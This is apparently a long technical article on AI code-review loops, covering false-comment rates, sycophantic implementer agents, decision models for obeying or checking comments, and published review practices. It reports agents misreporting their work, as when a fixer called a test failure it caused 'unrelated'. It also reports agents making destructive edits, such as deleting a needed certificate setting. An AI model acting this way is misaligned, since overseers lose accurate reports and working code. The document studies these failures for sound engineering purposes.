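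The table matches the three field studies' categories to these kinds as closely as their definitions allow. A dash means the study had no separate category for that kind.

| Kind | Lin and colleagues: 17,500 rejected comments | Cynthia and colleagues: 470 unresolved threads | Zhong and colleagues: 383 unadopted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 43% | 14% | 29% |
| Already handled | 5% | 3% | 16%, including unnecessary changes |
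| Out of scope | 10% | – | – |
| Matter of taste | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Missing project knowledge | 24% | 26% | – |

The columns for Cynthia and Zhong add up to much less than 100% because many of those comments were not bad. Developers had accepted them, postponed them or fixed the problem differently. For missing project knowledge, the table uses cases where developers defended a deliberate trade-off, intended behaviour or code written for the project's constraints.

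### What base rate to assume

For the tools of 2025, an implementer could reasonably start by assuming that about one comment in five is false and about half require no code change. The one-in-five figure is a judgment, because the estimates differ widely. About 24% of the CodeRabbit comments with replies were false positives. Zhong and colleagues' data also give about 24%, if the 383 suggestions they examined are typical of the 83.4% that developers did not adopt. The same calculation for the Cynthia study gives only about 4%, but it assumes that every resolved comment was right.

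The rate depends on the type of comment. In the CodeRabbit study, developers rejected about 56% of comments on functionality and the same share of those on maintainability, but they called 35% of the functionality comments invalid, compared with 25% of the maintainability comments. A reported bug is therefore more likely to be false than a suggested refactoring, which is more likely to be accurate but unwanted. Among the common types, comments on how the code interacts with other software were the most often invalid (41%), and comments on how it was organised were the least (24%). In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included replacement code and 64.6% of those that didn't.

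Newer models seem to make fewer false claims. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework, with tools to run the code. Two of the paper's authors work at Trust My Bot, whose agent software uses a reviewer of this kind. The reviewers rejected between 6% and 20% of the 35 correct patches, depending on the model and its effort setting. Of the 27 rejections, only one named a defect that does not occur. Eighteen named a real defect that the project's official fix also has, and another five named a real defect outside what the task asked for. Language models did this sorting and no person checked it, but it suggests that comments about real defects beyond the task's scope may now be a bigger problem than false ones. The reviewers also approved at least 45% of the wrong patches in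 every setting, although many of those patches failed tests that may demand more than the task did.

A base rate also depends on the code under review. The largest model, Opus 5.5, at medium effort rejected 29 of 55 wrong patches (53%) and 2 of 35 correct ones (6%). If those two rates stay fixed, the chance that a rejection is justified falls as the code improves:

| Share of patches that are wrong | Share of rejections that are justified |
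|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 17% | 65% |
| 5% | 33% |

The middle row uses Shen and colleagues' estimate of the share of wrong patches among Django patches that pass the benchmark's ordinary tests. The percentages are rough because the false-alarm rate is based on two rejections, but the trend matters more for a review loop. If earlier rounds have removed most of the bugs, a blocking finding in the third round is less likely to be right than one in the first, even with the same reviewer.

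## What happens when an implementer obeys every comment?

Obeying every comment usually doesn't change the test results. Sometimes it fixes a bug that the reviewer found, and occasionally it breaks working code. The most direct evidence is *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), an experiment in which the AI company Imbue had agents write, review and revise code. OpenAI had a different problem on a real product, where review loops could fail to converge until the team let the implementer disagree.

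### Imbue's experiment

Imbue split the work among an implementer, a reviewer and a fixer, which revised the code after the review. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark drawn from real software projects. Hidden tests scored each task. Some checked whether the requested change worked, and others checked whether existing features still did. In the cases Imbue describes in detail, Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote the code, and either Opus or Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, revised it. The fixer received the code, the comments and a prompt to fix the issues identified, but none of the implementer's reasoning. There was only one round, so no reviewer saw the revised code.

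The change in average score was not statistically significant, and in more than 70% of trials the score did not change at all. The tests missed some improvements in those trials. In one, the reviewer noticed that the code never recorded finishing a setup step, so every later call repeated it. The fixer corrected this, but the score stayed the same. Such tests would also miss edits that were pointless but harmless.

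Some scores rose when the implementer obeyed every comment. In one task, the implementer extended a firewall module in Ansible, a tool for managing servers, and its code passed 22 of 23 tests. The reviewer found two problems, and the revised code passed all 23. Both models used to revise the code achieved this, whether they received the full comments or only summaries.

To isolate the harm, Imbue had Vet, an open-source review agent, look for problems in 15 patches that already passed every test, so their scores could fall but not rise. Vet reported missing tests in six patches and logic errors or possible runtime failures in two others. After the fixers addressed these findings, one of the eight revised patches scored worse. The sample is tiny, and the 95% confidence interval for the true regression rate runs from less than 1% to 53%.

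### When the fix goes beyond the finding

Imbue calls changes that go beyond what a finding asked for "overreach", and found it common among the regressions. Its main example is a bug in qutebrowser, a web browser, which scaled percentages wrongly when it read colours. Opus fixed the bug and passed every test. Vet then made a reasonable request for tests covering percentages and boundary values. Sonnet added them, but also rewrote the rounding arithmetic, which nobody had asked for. When Sonnet ran the test suite, its rewrite caused an existing test to fail on the colour `rgba(255, 255, 255, 1.0)`, but it said the failure was unrelated to its changes and submitted the code.

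Sonnet therefore made two errors, and avoiding either one could have saved the patch. The test would still have passed if Sonnet had left the arithmetic alone. Sonnet could also have run the failing test on Opus's version, seen it pass, and undone the rewrite. A more accurate reviewer would not have helped, because the finding was sound. Refusing the finding would have kept the code correct but lost useful tests, so an implementer needs to be able to keep a fix small as well as decline one.

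Longer comments led to larger changes. Imbue measured 64 revisions across 16 tasks. The fixer received either the full review comments, which ran to more than 6,000 characters, or summaries of fewer than 1,000. The last column of the table leaves out the largest change in each row, assuming 16 revisions per row.

| Fixer and comments | Average lines changed | Largest change | Average without the largest |
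|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, full | 11 | 58 | 8 |
| Opus, summary | 9 | 52 | 6 |
| Sonnet, full | 46 | 343 | 26 |
| Sonnet, summary | 19 | 160 | 10 |

A single 343-line revision accounts for nearly half of the code Sonnet changed in response to full comments. Even without the largest change in each row, Sonnet changed more than twice as much code in response to full comments as to summaries. Comment length barely affected how much code Opus changed.

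Sonnet broke the requested feature in one Ansible patch when it followed the full review comments. Opus's patch had reworked how Ansible uses a Linux security library and passed 16 of 17 tests. The review reported a memory leak, a typo and some dead code. Given the summary, Sonnet dealt with all three in four lines and the score stayed at 16. Given the full comments, it restructured eight files, changing 113 lines, and the score fell to 8. All nine tests of the requested change now failed, so the eight passes must be the tests of existing behaviour, including the one that Opus's version had failed.

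Imbue's explanation is that a long analysis gives a weaker model enough material to invent its own approach and get it wrong. The table is consistent with that, but results from one patch aren't enough to establish it. Asking the reviewer for more explanation is also risky, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found that more elaborate prompts can make a model criticise correct code more often. But a bare summary may leave out the reasoning an implementer needs to judge whether a finding is right.

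Softening the fixer's prompt also helped. Imbue tried several versions, such as telling the fixer to address an issue only when confident that the fix is correct, or to skip anything it could not fix safely. The exact wording didn't seem to matter. Every version that let Sonnet skip hard issues reduced its overreach and eliminated the catastrophic regressions, while Opus behaved much as before. A fixer allowed to skip issues will presumably skip some valid findings too, and Imbue recommends that humans review whatever it leaves.

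### OpenAI's loop and its two prompt changes

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a small OpenAI team built without writing any code by hand. In five months, Codex agents wrote about a million lines of code, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, responds to the feedback and repeats the process until every agent reviewer approves. Human review is optional, and Codex consults people only when a decision needs their judgment.

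That article, from February 2026, doesn't mention any trouble with reviewers who are never satisfied, but Lopopolo described it two months later in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*. The team had told the implementer that it must at least acknowledge and respond to each comment, but this was evidently not enough to make it disagree. At first the implementer was "willing to be bullied by the PR reviewer", and some loops did not converge.

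The team then changed both prompts. It told reviewers to lean toward merging and to report only issues rated P2 or more serious, on a scale where P0 is a change that would wreck the codebase. It told the implementer that it could defer a comment or push back. Lopopolo explains that human reviewers often leave comments they don't expect anyone to act on immediately. He may comment on something that would double the size of a change and intend it only for the backlog. An agent that doesn't know it can defer the comment will follow it as an instruction.

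*Dual-Agent PR Loop*, a set of published notes on the interview, describes a rule that the reviewer raises only issues that block shipping. The interview's rule is looser, because a P2 finding probably doesn't have to block anything. A team that copied the rule from the notes could miss minor but real bugs that OpenAI's reviewers would still report.

Lopopolo gives no figures for how often loops converged before and after the changes. The team changed both prompts, so its experience can't show which change mattered more. A reviewer that reports less would shorten the loop even if the implementer still obeyed every comment. The setting was also forgiving, because the agents worked in a new repository and a human had to approve a test of the app before each release. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the approach will work elsewhere without similar investment.

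### Why models defer

Lopopolo blames models' habit of following instructions. Developers train models to do what a prompt asks, and a review comment in the prompt looks like part of the task. Another possible cause is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user against the evidence, which researchers had documented in chat models by 2023. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a commonly suspected source of sycophancy. It trains a model to produce replies that people rate highly, and people may reward agreement as well as accuracy.

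The two causes call for different remedies. If a model edits only because the prompt told it to, giving it permission to refuse should stop those edits, as it did with Imbue's fixer. Permission helps less when the comment has changed the model's view of the code.

*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy et al., 2026) tested whether models follow comments they can recognise as wrong. Five models were given 538 short Python programs, each with a bug. In one condition, a comment identified the real cause of the bug. In another, a comment confidently attributed the bug to code that did not cause it. The table gives the share of programs that passed all their tests after the model's edit.

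| Model | Correct comment | Wrong comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

The researchers also asked each model, in a separate request, whether the wrong comment had identified the real cause, and the models mostly said it had not. This doesn't fully support Jaiswal and colleagues' conclusion that models know a comment is wrong and follow it anyway. The models couldn't see their answers to this question when they edited the code. The researchers describe asking it only about wrong comments, so a model that called every comment wrong would seem just as good at spotting errors.

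The gap between the columns also overstates the damage from wrong comments, because a correct comment helps with bugs that the model could not have found alone. It is fairer to compare wrong comments with a third condition, in which the model received no comment. For the last three models in the table, a wrong comment led to fewer working programs than no comment.

A further test used only programs that a wrong comment had made worse. The models got up to five more rounds, each with a failing test and a new wrong comment, and became no better at resisting the comments as the failures continued. Because the models had already been misled by a wrong comment in every case selected, the results are little evidence of how often this happens. But they do show that a model given a failing test alongside a wrong comment won't necessarily act on the test.

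*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) offers evidence that a complaint can also change a model's assessment of the code. Five Gemini models judged whether code met each of its requirements, then judged again after a user complained without naming a failing case. They reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments that a requirement was met. Their confidence fell by about the same amount whether the code was right or wrong, so they had treated the complaint as general evidence against the code.

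In a related test on reports and calculations, models spoiled 41 of 75 correct drafts after a user wrongly criticised them. The number fell to 9 when the models wrote down their main claims and evidence before seeing the criticism, but only to 34 when they did so afterwards. This suggests that by then the models had already reinterpreted their evidence in light of the complaint. The 75 cases are the same 15 drafts given to five models, so they amount to fewer than 75 independent tests.

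Models also defer to other models. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) studied debates in which agents see one another's answers, and found that agents switched from correct answers to incorrect ones. A prompt that rewarded correctness over agreement did not appear to reduce these switches. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites research in which sycophancy between agents led to premature agreement and made a group less accurate than a single agent. These debates were not about code changes, but the agents were already free to disagree, so permission to disagree may not be enough to keep an implementer from deferring to a confident reviewer.

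### How often false criticism damages correct work

Needless edits are much more common than broken code. In Bui's coding sessions, a simulated user sometimes complained about correct work, and agents edited files after 56% to 80% of these complaints, depending on the model. Gemini 4.0 Argon, the newest model, edited files after 58% of them but broke the requirement in question only 8% of the time. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 80% and 5%. Edits that leave the requirement intact still enlarge the diff and give the reviewer new code to comment on.

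In another of Bui's experiments, which is closer to a review loop, the agent finished and tested a patch before a reviewer disputed one requirement. Hidden tests determined who was right. When the reviewer was wrong, the four models tested broke the requirement in 9% to 21% of cases.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates when the agent could not check the accusation. In each of its 365 tasks, the work reached a correct state, and then a message or file falsely blamed it for a later failure. The facts that would have refuted the accusation were on systems the agent could not reach, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 12.5% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60%. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the certificate setting that a website needed for secure connections, although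 it had acknowledged that no replacement existed.

Claude Opus 5 caused damage in only 20% of runs, but in more than half of those it cited the evidence for the existing work before making the wrong change. Requiring new, checkable evidence before the agent undid verified work cut the damage rate from 42% to 13% across two other models. However, the benchmark contains only false accusations, so an agent that ignored all of them would do no damage. Many review findings are also easier to check than these accusations, because the implementer can see the relevant code.

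An obedient implementer can do damage even when nobody makes a false claim. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated developer ask Codex and Claude Code ten times in a row to refactor code (improve its structure without changing what it does). The code was mostly short, clean solutions to standard problems, and the developer never named anything to improve. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 requests (15%). The first request produced most of the improvement on standard quality measures. Later edits added code and made its parts more dependent on one another, and agents resumed editing after declaring the work finished.

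Jiang and colleagues deliberately made the simulated developer unreasonable, and an agent that refactors when told to has some excuse. But a reviewer that asks for "cleaner" code in every round puts the implementer in much the same position, and the reviewer is likely to keep finding something to change.

### The case for obedience

Most review comments are not false, so an implementer told to stand firm may reject good comments along with bad ones. In one of Bui's tests, users reported real bugs while the agent was still writing the code. When prompted to stand firm or to rely on its own review, Gemini 3.5 Flash left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of these reports. Each method was tested on only about a dozen reports, but a larger test on academic questions had a similar result. Prompts that pushed models harder to stand firm made them resist more mistaken hints but also reject more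 valid ones.

Companies also sell obedience as a feature. In *Closing the Agent Loop* (2026), Cognition announced that its coding agent, Devin, could automatically fix the problems that review bots report. Cognition writes that its pull requests became "much more free of bugs" but gives no data, and it admits that the feature greatly increased its use of the model. Devin also responds to test failures, security scanners and programs that check code against fixed rules. Obeying these checks is easier to defend, since the implementer can usually rerun them to see whether the fix worked.

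Imbue's controlled test also offers limited support for obedience. Seven of the eight patches that received findings lost no tests during revision, and most gained tests or minor fixes. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) raises the possibility that sycophancy between agents can be useful, because an agent that gives way easily can also adopt another agent's correct answer.

Bui's results allow a rough estimate of when obedience pays. In coding sessions with equal shares of valid and mistaken complaints, Gemini 3.8 Flash had no special instructions about criticism. It fixed 52% of the real bugs that users reported. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of complaint, was 0.735, which implies that it broke about 5% of the working requirements that users wrongly criticised. If v is the share of complaints that are valid, the expected gain per complaint is

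0.52v − 0.05(1 − v),

which is positive whenever v is above about 9%. When the same model reviewed finished patches, it broke 17% of the requirements that the reviewer wrongly disputed. With that figure, and the same rate of successful fixes, the threshold rises to about 24%.

By either figure, obeying every comment beats ignoring every comment unless the reviewer is very unreliable. This holds even in the last section's example of a late round, where only a third of rejections were justified. But the estimate treats a broken feature as no worse than an unfixed bug, and it doesn't count needless edits. The mistaken complaints in Bui's sessions were also mostly short and vague. A detailed false finding may do more harm because it specifies exactly what to change. The case for letting an implementer challenge comments therefore depends on whether the implementer can tell bad comments from good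 ones.

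## When should an implementer challenge a comment?

An implementer should challenge a comment when it has evidence that the comment is wrong or that the requested change doesn't belong in the task. For most reported bugs, it can get that evidence by running the code, which is usually less trouble than acting on a wrong comment or rejecting a correct one. Comments about taste, scope or the purpose of the task need a different first response.

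### Comments that a test or a document can settle

The easiest case is a claim that the code fails on some input. Suppose the online shop from the earlier example adds a function for product ratings:

```
def average_rating(ratings):
    if not ratings:
        return None
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

Suppose a reviewer reports that `average_rating` divides by zero when a product has no ratings. The implementer should call `average_rating([])` before editing anything. If the call crashes, the implementer should fix the bug and keep the call as a test. If it returns `None`, the implementer should leave the code alone and reply with the call, its result and the line that handles an empty list. *Models should verify each other*, a University of Texas at Austin lecture on having one AI model review another's code, also recommends trying to reproduce a failure before fixing it or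 refuting the claim.

A comment can also describe the code accurately and still contradict the specification:

```
# Specification 4.2: the 50-euro threshold applies before discounts.
if price_before_discount >= 50:
    fee = 0
```

The reviewer wants the shop to use the discounted price when deciding who gets free delivery, because a customer who pays 40 euros after a coupon now qualifies. The specification requires this current behavior, so the implementer should keep the code and cite section 4.2. When code and specification differ, S4U Methodology's *The Code Review Cycle* allows either fixing the code or updating the specification and giving a reason. The implementer shouldn't update the specification on its own, since an agent that can do so can win any argument. If the reviewer has a good argument against the rule itself, the specification's owner has to decide.

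Sometimes two comments contradict each other:

```
def find_customer(customer_id):
    return customers.get(customer_id)  # None if there is no such customer
```

Suppose one reviewer wants a function to raise an error for an unknown customer, and another wants it to keep returning `None`. The implementer should leave the function as it is for now, quote both findings in one reply, and look for a reason to choose one over the other. If every caller already checks for `None`, that is a good reason to keep returning it. If there is no such reason either way, the implementer should ask for a single instruction.

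Superpowers is a collection of instruction files for coding agents. In one of them, *receiving-code-review*, obra tells the agent to implement nothing while any item in a review is unclear, because the items may be related. An agent that starts with the easy items could implement one of two conflicting items before noticing the conflict.

### Comments about taste, scope and purpose

The next comment is a nit:

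```
if len(cart) == 0:
    return 0
```

The reviewer would write `if not cart:`, which does the same thing for a list. The implementer can accept the suggestion if it matches the surrounding code and affects only a line the change already edits. Otherwise, the implementer should acknowledge the comment and move on, without having to prove the reviewer wrong. Such disputes may be becoming more important. Lin and colleagues report that the share of invalid suggestions from CodeRabbit fell by 7.5% after its release, while the share that clashed with developers' practices rose.

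A request can be sensible and still fall outside the task. Here the task is to correct the delivery threshold:

```
-    if total > 50:
+    if total >= 50:
         return 0
```

If the reviewer asks the implementer to support other currencies as well, the implementer should leave that out of this change and record the request in the team's issue tracker. It can also check whether anyone needs the feature. In one of obra's examples, a reviewer asks for metrics tracking with a database, date filters and an export function. The agent searches the codebase, finds that nothing uses the existing endpoint and suggests removing it. But the implementer should tell a human at once about a serious security flaw in nearby code, even if the fix belongs in another change.

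The last kind of comment questions the task itself. Suppose the task was to let customers reset their passwords by entering only an email address:

```
def reset_password(email, new_password):
    users[email].password_hash = hash_password(new_password)
```

When the code does what the task asked but the reviewer objects that anyone who knows a customer's address could take over the account, the implementer can't answer by citing the task, because the reviewer is disputing the task itself. The implementer also has no authority to redesign the feature. It should stop, state the unsafe assumption and its consequences, and hand the question to a human. UT Austin also recommends this, and adds that someone should record the human's decision.

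### Obey, refuse or check first

Whether a comment is worth checking depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the comment is right, C the effort of making the change, and V the effort of checking the comment. L is the loss if the implementer ignores a right comment, and H is the harm if it acts on a wrong one.

An implementer that obeys always pays C and also does harm H if the comment is wrong. One that refuses loses L if the comment is right and nothing otherwise. One that checks first always pays V, but makes the change only if the comment turns out to be right. If the check never errs, the expected losses are:

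- obey: C + (1 − p)H
- refuse: pL
- check first: V + pC

The table uses invented values for a doubtful comment: p = 0.3, H = 4, C = 1 and V = 0.5. Only L differs between the rows.

| Comment | L | Obey | Refuse | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 10 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Security flaw | 100 | 3.8 | 30 | 0.8 |
| Nit | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.15 | 0.8 |

Checking is by far the least burdensome response to either kind of bug report. The edit for the nit takes more effort than it is worth, even if the comment is correct, so the implementer should skip both the edit and the check.

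More generally, checking is better than refusing when V is less than p(L − C), and better than obeying when V is less than (1 − p)(C + H). With the values for an ordinary bug, checking is best when p is between about 6% and 90%, as it is for most comments. If one comment in five is false, a rough average for the tools of 2025, p is 0.8 and checking still has a lower expected loss than obeying (1.3 against 1.8). For the security flaw, the lower limit drops to about 0.5%, so the implementer should hardly ever dismiss such a report without checking it.

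The model assumes that the implementer's fix for a real bug works and that a refusal is final, although an unconvinced reviewer will probably raise the finding again and add another round to the loop. Both assumptions make the downsides look smaller than they are.

### When no reliable check exists

Some bugs are hard to reproduce. A race condition, for example, appears only when two operations run in a particular order, and it may not show up in a hundred test runs. If no check is available, obeying has a lower expected loss than refusing when p is greater than (C + H)/(L + H). That threshold is about 36% for the ordinary bug and about 5% for the security flaw, so at p = 0.3 the implementer should refuse the change for the ordinary bug but make the one for the security flaw.

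An unreliable check can be worse than none. Suppose a check confirms only 80% of right comments and wrongly confirms 10% of wrong ones, and the implementer acts on the result. The expected loss for the ordinary bug is 1.7, still the lowest of the three options. For the security flaw it is 7.1, almost twice the expected loss from obeying the comment, because the check misses a fifth of the real flaws. Relying on the check would be better than obeying only if it confirmed more than 91% of them.

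In coding sessions that mixed valid and mistaken complaints, Bui tested instructing agents to rerun the relevant tests before responding, and to leave the code unchanged if everything the complaint referred to passed. Across four Gemini models, the share of mistaken complaints that led an agent to break a working requirement fell from 15% to 7%. But the agents also fixed only 38% of the real bugs reported, compared with 56% without the instruction. They were still writing the code, so their tests probably didn't cover many of those bugs. Using the values for an ordinary bug, the errors did slightly more harm overall with the instruction than without it (2.0 against 1.7), even without counting the burden of running the tests. Each rate is based on fewer than 50 complaints.

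An implementer that can't check a comment can ask the reviewer for a failing case. The reviewer then does the checking, so the same formula applies, with the time and effort of asking in place of V. Asking is especially useful when both mistakes would be serious. In one task from Mao and colleagues, an account manager claimed that a client's system monitored a different folder from the one the agent had set up for deliveries. The agent had no access to that system. Claude Sonnet 5 kept the setup because it had received no new facts, while other models undid it or turned the delivery off.

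Bui's own method, in which the agent lists its main claims before it reads a complaint, also relies on asking. The agent rates its confidence in each claim, and its response depends on that rating and on how specific the complaint is:

| Confidence in the disputed claim | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | Keep the code and ask which case failed | Check the reported failure |
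| Below 50% | Ask one question if several claims could be at fault | Fix the disputed part |

In one session, a simulated user wrote that the cookie handling in a finished feature didn't "seem right" and asked the agent to redo it. An agent without the list rewrote the code and broke three of 153 passing tests, while an agent with the list kept the code and asked which case needed changing.

The scheme doesn't account for the stakes, so an agent that is 60% confident would treat a vague security warning like a vague complaint about formatting. Confidence is also a poor reason to refuse outright. When Bui made agents keep every claim they rated at 75% or higher, whatever the complaint, balanced accuracy fell to about 0.5 on all four models tested, a score an agent could get by ignoring every complaint.

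### What counts as evidence

A good challenge gives the reviewer evidence to examine, and the best evidence is usually the result of running the disputed case on the current code. If the case fails, the reviewer is right about what the code does, and the only remaining question is whether that behavior is intended. A general report that all tests pass is much weaker evidence. For example, a test of `average_rating` with ratings of 3 and 5 would pass whether or not the function could handle an empty list.

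The UT Austin lecture gives an example of a well-supported challenge. An implementer has fixed a bug that mixed up the stored data of different tenants (separate customers who share one system). The reviewer says no test covers two tenants that each have a user with the same number. The implementer replies with the name and line of an existing test that covers this case, and adds that the test fails on the old code. The failure matters because a test that passes on both the old and the fixed code can't show that the bug is gone.

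The better a test's coverage, the more a pass counts against the comment. Suppose p, the probability that the comment is right, is 0.3. By Bayes' rule, p falls to about 4% after passing a test that would expose the bug nine times out of ten. If the test would expose the bug only two times out of ten, p falls only to about 26%, so failing to confirm a concern does not refute it. After the weaker test, refusing to fix the security flaw would still have an expected loss of about 26, compared with about 4 for making the change.

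When a comment overlooked something, citing the relevant line of code is often enough, and a reviewer can check it quickly. The line shows that a safeguard exists, but the program may not reach it in the disputed case. A written decision can establish what the code is supposed to do, but not whether the code does it. Mao and colleagues identify misleading material in a project's own files as one of the riskier ways for a false accusation to reach an agent, so an implementer should cite decisions made by people with authority over the project and be wary of notes that another agent left in those files.

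Repeating a complaint adds no evidence. In another of Bui's sessions, an agent had met all six goals of its task and rightly kept its work after a vague complaint. It then listed that complaint in its notes as evidence that the code needed revision. After a second complaint, it rewrote the module, and the new version met only one of the six goals. Notes can also contain no evidence. On exam questions where the agents had no tools, they often answered Bui's request for evidence with filler such as "checked manually", which slightly reduced accuracy.

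The implementer should also support its excuses with evidence. If it dismisses a failing test as unrelated to its change, as the fixer did in Imbue's experiment, it should show that the test also fails without the change.

### Three written practices

The Superpowers skill, the University of Texas lecture and one developer's prompt all let the implementer disagree, but they require different things of it.

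| | obra's skill | UT Austin's lecture | *Observations From Building a PR Review Loop* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible responses | Implement, ask or push back | Address, push back, investigate or acknowledge | Dismiss, fix or escalate |
| Basis for a refusal | Technical reasons, working tests or code | Evidence that the reviewer can verify | A statement of what the implementer found |
| If the implementer can't verify the comment | Say so and ask how to proceed | Investigate | Keep checking, or escalate |
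| Who examines the refusal | Not specified | The reviewer, in the next round | The reviewer, who sees only the diff |

The *receiving-code-review* skill (skills.sh, 2026) is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Its instructions are to trust the agent's human partner and be sceptical of outside reviewers. Before acting on an outside comment, the agent must check, among other things, whether the suggestion would break existing functions and whether there is a reason for the current code. The skill's listing page shows about 235,600 installations, which indicates that it is popular but not that it works.

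The skill also bans expressions of thanks and replies such as "You're absolutely right!", which it treats as a substitute for checking. If the agent pushed back and was wrong, it should state what it has now verified and make the change without a long apology. Several rules assume a human is present. In an unattended loop, an agent that asks whether to investigate or proceed will get no answer unless the team has arranged for someone to receive the question.

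The lecture's format suits an unattended loop better. The reviewer numbers its findings, and the implementer must list each number exactly once under one of four headings. A missing, repeated or invented number makes the reply invalid, so a simple program could catch an implementer that skips a finding without comment. The reviewer can't edit the repository but can read it, so it can look up the test or line the implementer cites.

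The developer told the implementer in its prompt that it could respond differently to each point and that the reviewer had seen only the diff. The developer also put the burden of proof on the implementer, writing that being unable to confirm a concern "is not a dismissal, it is a shrug". The developer reports that the loop was more likely to end in approval with this prompt, but gives no figures.

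More approvals don't necessarily mean better code. This reviewer can't open the files the implementer cites, so it has to trust the implementer's account of them. Many of the developer's repositories also merge a change automatically once the reviewer approves it, so if the implementer confidently but mistakenly dismisses a comment, the unfixed problem could go straight into the product.

*GenoMAS* (2025), a system in which agents write programs to analyse genetic data, doesn't even require a reason for rejecting a comment. Its prompt tells the programming agent that reviews may contain errors and to keep the original code wherever it disagrees. A team could combine this permission to refuse with the lecture's numbered replies and the developer's burden of proof, although nobody has published measurements of any of these practices.

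### Is the implementer biased toward its own work?

An implementer that can refuse comments is judging complaints about its own work, and models can rate their own work too generously. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software projects and rate whether the patches were correct. The models rated a working patch above a faulty one 99% of the time when the patch appeared in a new conversation, 92% when they rated it in the turn after writing it, and 89% when they wrote and rated it in the same response.

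The inflated ratings were mostly for faulty patches, which are the ones valid findings are about. Giving a model more room to reason did not reliably help. In a related test on insecure patches, telling the model in a fresh conversation that it was the author made little difference. The bias therefore seems to come from judging the code in the same conversation where the model wrote it.

Other research finds that models can be both too resistant to feedback and too easily swayed by it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that models stuck to their first answers but gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question, with feedback from another model that had access to the correct answer.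 On competition mathematics, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the score they could have reached by using all the feedback. The paper attributes most of the remaining errors to resistance to feedback, but a model that understood the feedback and still couldn't do the calculation would produce similar results. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested code review.

A model's preference for its own answers may be justified. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that simple measures of self-preference make a model look biased when its answers really are better. The reviewer may also be biased. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* cites research suggesting that AI judges can favour output that resembles their own, so a reviewer may object to code mainly because it would have written it differently.

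Still, there is a real risk that an agent will dismiss a valid complaint. Bui had reviewers dispute finished patches, and some of their complaints identified real bugs. The table shows how often the agent left the code unchanged after one of these complaints. Each figure is based on 12 to 42 complaints.

| Gemini model | No special instructions | Told to stand firm without new evidence | Listed its claims beforehand |
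|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 55% | 38% | 71% |
| 3.5 Flash | 0% | 18% | 12% |
| 3.6 Flash | 0% | 12% | 21% |
| 3.8 Flash | 17% | 35% | 38% |

In this test, all four models left more valid complaints unaddressed when they used the method in the last column, although Bui presents it as a way to protect verified work without ignoring real mistakes. One possible reason, suggested by Khullar and colleagues' results, is that an agent may be overconfident about its faulty claims when it lists them in the same conversation where it wrote the code. Three of the four models still completed more tasks with the method, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's completion rate rose from 13% to 26%.

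Whether the extra dismissals are acceptable depends on L. If every edit made after a valid complaint counts as a fix, Gemini 3.8 Flash's expected loss with the values for an ordinary bug is between 1.0 and 1.2 in all three conditions. With L = 100, the loss is 5.5 without special instructions and more than 10 in each of the other two conditions.

An implementer also can't assume a problem is imaginary just because it didn't notice the problem itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models tried to repair flawed answers with and without outside feedback. Feedback raised the share of flaws they fixed by 9 to 35 percentage points, and smaller models gained the most.

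The implementer should be able to raise a challenge, but someone else should judge it. Khullar and colleagues note that the bias they describe is fairly easy to avoid by moving the work into a new conversation. A fresh copy of the model could receive the code, the finding and the implementer's evidence, and run the cited test itself. For a blocking finding, the challenge should succeed only if that independent check supports it.

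## Can the agents settle a dispute between themselves?

Two agents can settle a dispute about what code does if they have to show each other evidence. If their instructions only encourage agreement, they may dismiss a real bug to reach it. In one of the few direct tests on code, *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) had two agents argue over a review before a third agent edited anything.

### How Adversarial Review works

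The method uses an implementer, a reviewer and a critic, which checks the review. All three ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Nobody may edit the code while the reviewer and the critic are arguing:

```
repeat:
    review  = reviewer.read(change)
    verdict = critic.check(change, review)
    if review lists no flaws and critic agrees:
        stop: accept the change

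    rounds = 1
    while critic disagrees and rounds < 5:
        review  = reviewer.answer(verdict)
        verdict = critic.check(change, review)
        rounds  = rounds + 1

    change = implementer.revise(change, review)
```

The critic checks whether every problem in the review is a real bug and whether the reviewer missed any. In the original version, it ends with "agree" or "disagree" and a one-line reason. If it disagrees, the reviewer writes a new review, and the exchange continues for at most five rounds. The implementer then revises the code, and the next version gets a fresh review. The pseudocode assumes that the implementer receives the latest review if the five rounds run out.

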